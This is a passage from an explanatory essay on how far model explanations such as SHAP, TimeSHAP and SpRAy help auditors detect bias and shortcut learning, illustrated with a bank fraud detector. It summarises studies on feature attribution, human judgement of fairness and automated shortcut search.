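Despite the theorem, the attribution of 0.090 to age supports the main conclusion, that the detector uses age somewhere, because an exact Shapley value is always zero for a feature the model ignores. The theorem does rule out inferring from this attribution that a flagged client's score would fall if the client were a few years younger.

The theorem also does not apply to the comparison between an older client and one of average age. TimeSHAP's baseline is a single average value. If the average age is 45 and the client is 71, a question about the whole range down to 45 includes the baseline, so the first assumption fails. In the table above, the attribution correctly gives the difference between the scores at 71 and 45 for all four detectors. With many features, the attribution can differ from this difference in scores, so changing the age and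 rerunning the model remains the better test. The audit's finding about false positive rates does not depend on attributions.

A low attribution to age would have been less informative. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model with two input features and data points that lie on a ring. The model depends on the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. This happens because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values off the ring, and the model's behaviour there cancels the effect.

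They solve this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the attributions. They proved that a small average on the shuffled data does mean that the feature matters little, even if KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values badly. Shuffling creates many impossible records, but the attribution method uses such records anyway, and a cancellation among them can no longer go undetected. The proof assumes baseline values drawn from the data, so a bank that used TimeSHAP's single average as the baseline could not rely on the proof directly.

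A dishonest developer can also make a biased model's explanations look innocent.

### Judging fairness with an explanation at hand

Even an accurate explanation helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* by asking 350 people to judge whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loan records were real, but the researchers had added either each applicant's gender or a university. Some of the universities were women's colleges, which made the university a proxy for gender. The researchers trained the models to be biased against women. In the cases shown to participants, the models predicted that 60% of men and 40% of women would repay on time.

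Some participants saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. People whose chart included gender recognised the unfairness more often than those who saw no chart, but a chart that included the university made no significant difference to people's judgement of fairness. In both cases, people with charts accepted fewer women than people without charts. The researchers suggest that explanations may help people justify an unfair prediction instead of challenging it.

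The small number of applicants partly explains the result for the proxy. Each participant saw ten applicants at a time, and the model favoured three of the five men and two of the five women. Nobody could infer a bias from so few cases, so participants had to recognise a suspicious feature. "Gender" looks suspicious even in a single chart, but the name of a college does so only to someone who knows who studies there and makes the connection to gender. An analyst who reviews blocked payments one by one is in a similar position.

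After the first ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model was biased, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. Participants without charts were more likely to call the model unfair after this fuller disclosure, but their decisions did not become significantly more equal. For participants whose charts included the university, disclosure improved both their judgement and the equality of their decisions. Explanations therefore helped once someone had told participants about the bias, much as in the experiments with planted signals.

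The study has limits as evidence about banks. The participants were crowd workers, the models were simple and the inputs were not sequences. The researchers measured fairness by acceptance rates, but in the data they constructed, women repaid on time less often, so people who followed the biased model more closely were also more accurate on that data. When the chart included gender, though, they also rejected more applicants who would have repaid.

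The style of an explanation also affects which faults people notice. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested four styles on more than 160 crowd workers. Some styles were better at exposing a problem that affected the whole model, and others at exposing unequal treatment of particular cases. People's existing views about algorithmic fairness also influenced their reactions, so two auditors could see the same explanation and disagree about whether it showed a fault.

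### Searching thousands of maps for a pattern

Computers can search many explanations for patterns that nobody would notice in a single one. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups similar attribution maps, so that images classified for different reasons should end up in different clusters. A person then examines the clusters and decides whether any of them represents a shortcut.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested this under difficult conditions. Most of their image collections had 1,000 images, with only eight training images in each group that broke the false pattern. They made two versions of most collections, with different distributions of the shortcut. The last column gives the share of correct labels across groups in the versions where SpRAy was usable:

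| Task | Shortcut | Versions where SpRAy was usable | Correct labels per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 2 of 2 | 82–100% |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 1 of 2 | 20–99% |
| Cancer in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | 1 of 2 | 65–100% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 1 of 1 | 63–97% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 0 of 2 | none |

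SpRAy worked consistently only for the simplest shortcut, and it failed for gender, the one protected attribute in the test. Gender shows in a photograph through many small signs, such as hairstyle, make-up and chin shape, much as age shows in a bank history through many small purchases. Even the successes required extensive adjustment and visual inspection by people who already knew what the shortcut was, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced them.

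But the search also found patterns that nobody had planned. SpRAy grouped some tissue images by a black bar that covered part of the image and appeared in only one class. In the hair-colour task, it often grouped images by background colour. The researchers could not measure how these features affected accuracy because they had no labels for them. Both patterns are still examples of an explanation method suggesting an unsuspected shortcut, even if they interfered with its search for the intended one.

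The same study found that explanations were more reliable for repairing faults than for discovering them. When methods received the true groups, an explanation-based method performed best in eight of nine tests. The most successful method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, does not require anyone to name the shortcut. It alters an image until the model changes its answer, and an expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the correct answer is the same, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. In one version of the hair-colour task, this raised the average accuracy across groups from 76.2% to 87.2%.

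These tests used a network trained on balanced data in place of an expert, which is more help than most developers would have. A bank would need an analyst to judge whether an artificially altered history still looked like a takeover, which is much harder than judging whether a person in a picture is blond.

Finding unknown shortcuts remains an open problem in 2026. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge for current methods, and *SPELUNKA* (2026) repeats that explanations cannot account for artefacts nobody knows about. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to do without a human inspector by looking for concepts that an image model links strongly to a class but that rarely occur with it in unbiased data. The method requires knowing how often the concept and the class should occur together, which is difficult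 for fraud because the true relation between age and risk is disputed.

### A cheap source of leads

Defenders of explanations can accept most of these results and still argue that an explanation only has to suggest something worth testing. They can add that an audit cannot make such a suggestion by itself, because someone must first choose which groups to compare.

This argument is weakest for age, sex and race. Banks know these are sensitive and can audit them routinely if they have the data, so a routine audit would have found the disparity in the takeover detector without TimeSHAP. The argument is stronger for groups nobody has thought to audit, such as clients who share a device with a carer. If each of 43 features is split into high and low values, pairs of features define 3,612 groups. A bank that tested them all at the usual 5% level could expect about 180 apparent disparities by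 chance. Explanations could narrow the groups to a short list worth testing. A bank can also compute them before it has confirmed which alarms were false.

If the bank tests each lead from an explanation before acting on it, false alarms matter less than missed faults, which produce no lead to test. Explanations can also take much more computation than a simpler search. TimeSHAP ran the takeover detector on up to 32,000 altered histories for one explanation, whereas trying five new values for each of 43 features, one feature at a time, takes 215 runs. The simpler search would miss features that matter only in combination, but it would probably have found a strong reliance on age if it changed the age at every event.

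Leads can also come from the data instead of from explanations. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe an automated search for shortcuts in text:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a rule that a computer can check.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that correlate with a label, and a second set of examples has to confirm the correlation.
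3. Another step rewrites texts to remove a pattern while keeping their meaning, and measures whether the classifier's prediction changes.

When applied to classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, the search rediscovered two known shortcuts, negative words and overlapping vocabulary, without anyone naming them. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns that reached the last step, and RoBERTa on six, so the models did not always use a correlation that was in the data. Researchers had published both shortcuts years earlier, so the language model may have learned about them from its training data, which makes this a weaker test of discovery than it appears.

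Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to repair a detector of abusive comments. Their repair used no demographic labels but matched one based on hand-labelled groups, with an accuracy of 70.1% for the worst-served group. This is the best evidence here against the claim that someone must name the group first. But the researchers still needed labels for eight identities to measure accuracy for the worst-served group. Similarly, a bank would need its clients' ages to check whether a repair had helped older clients.
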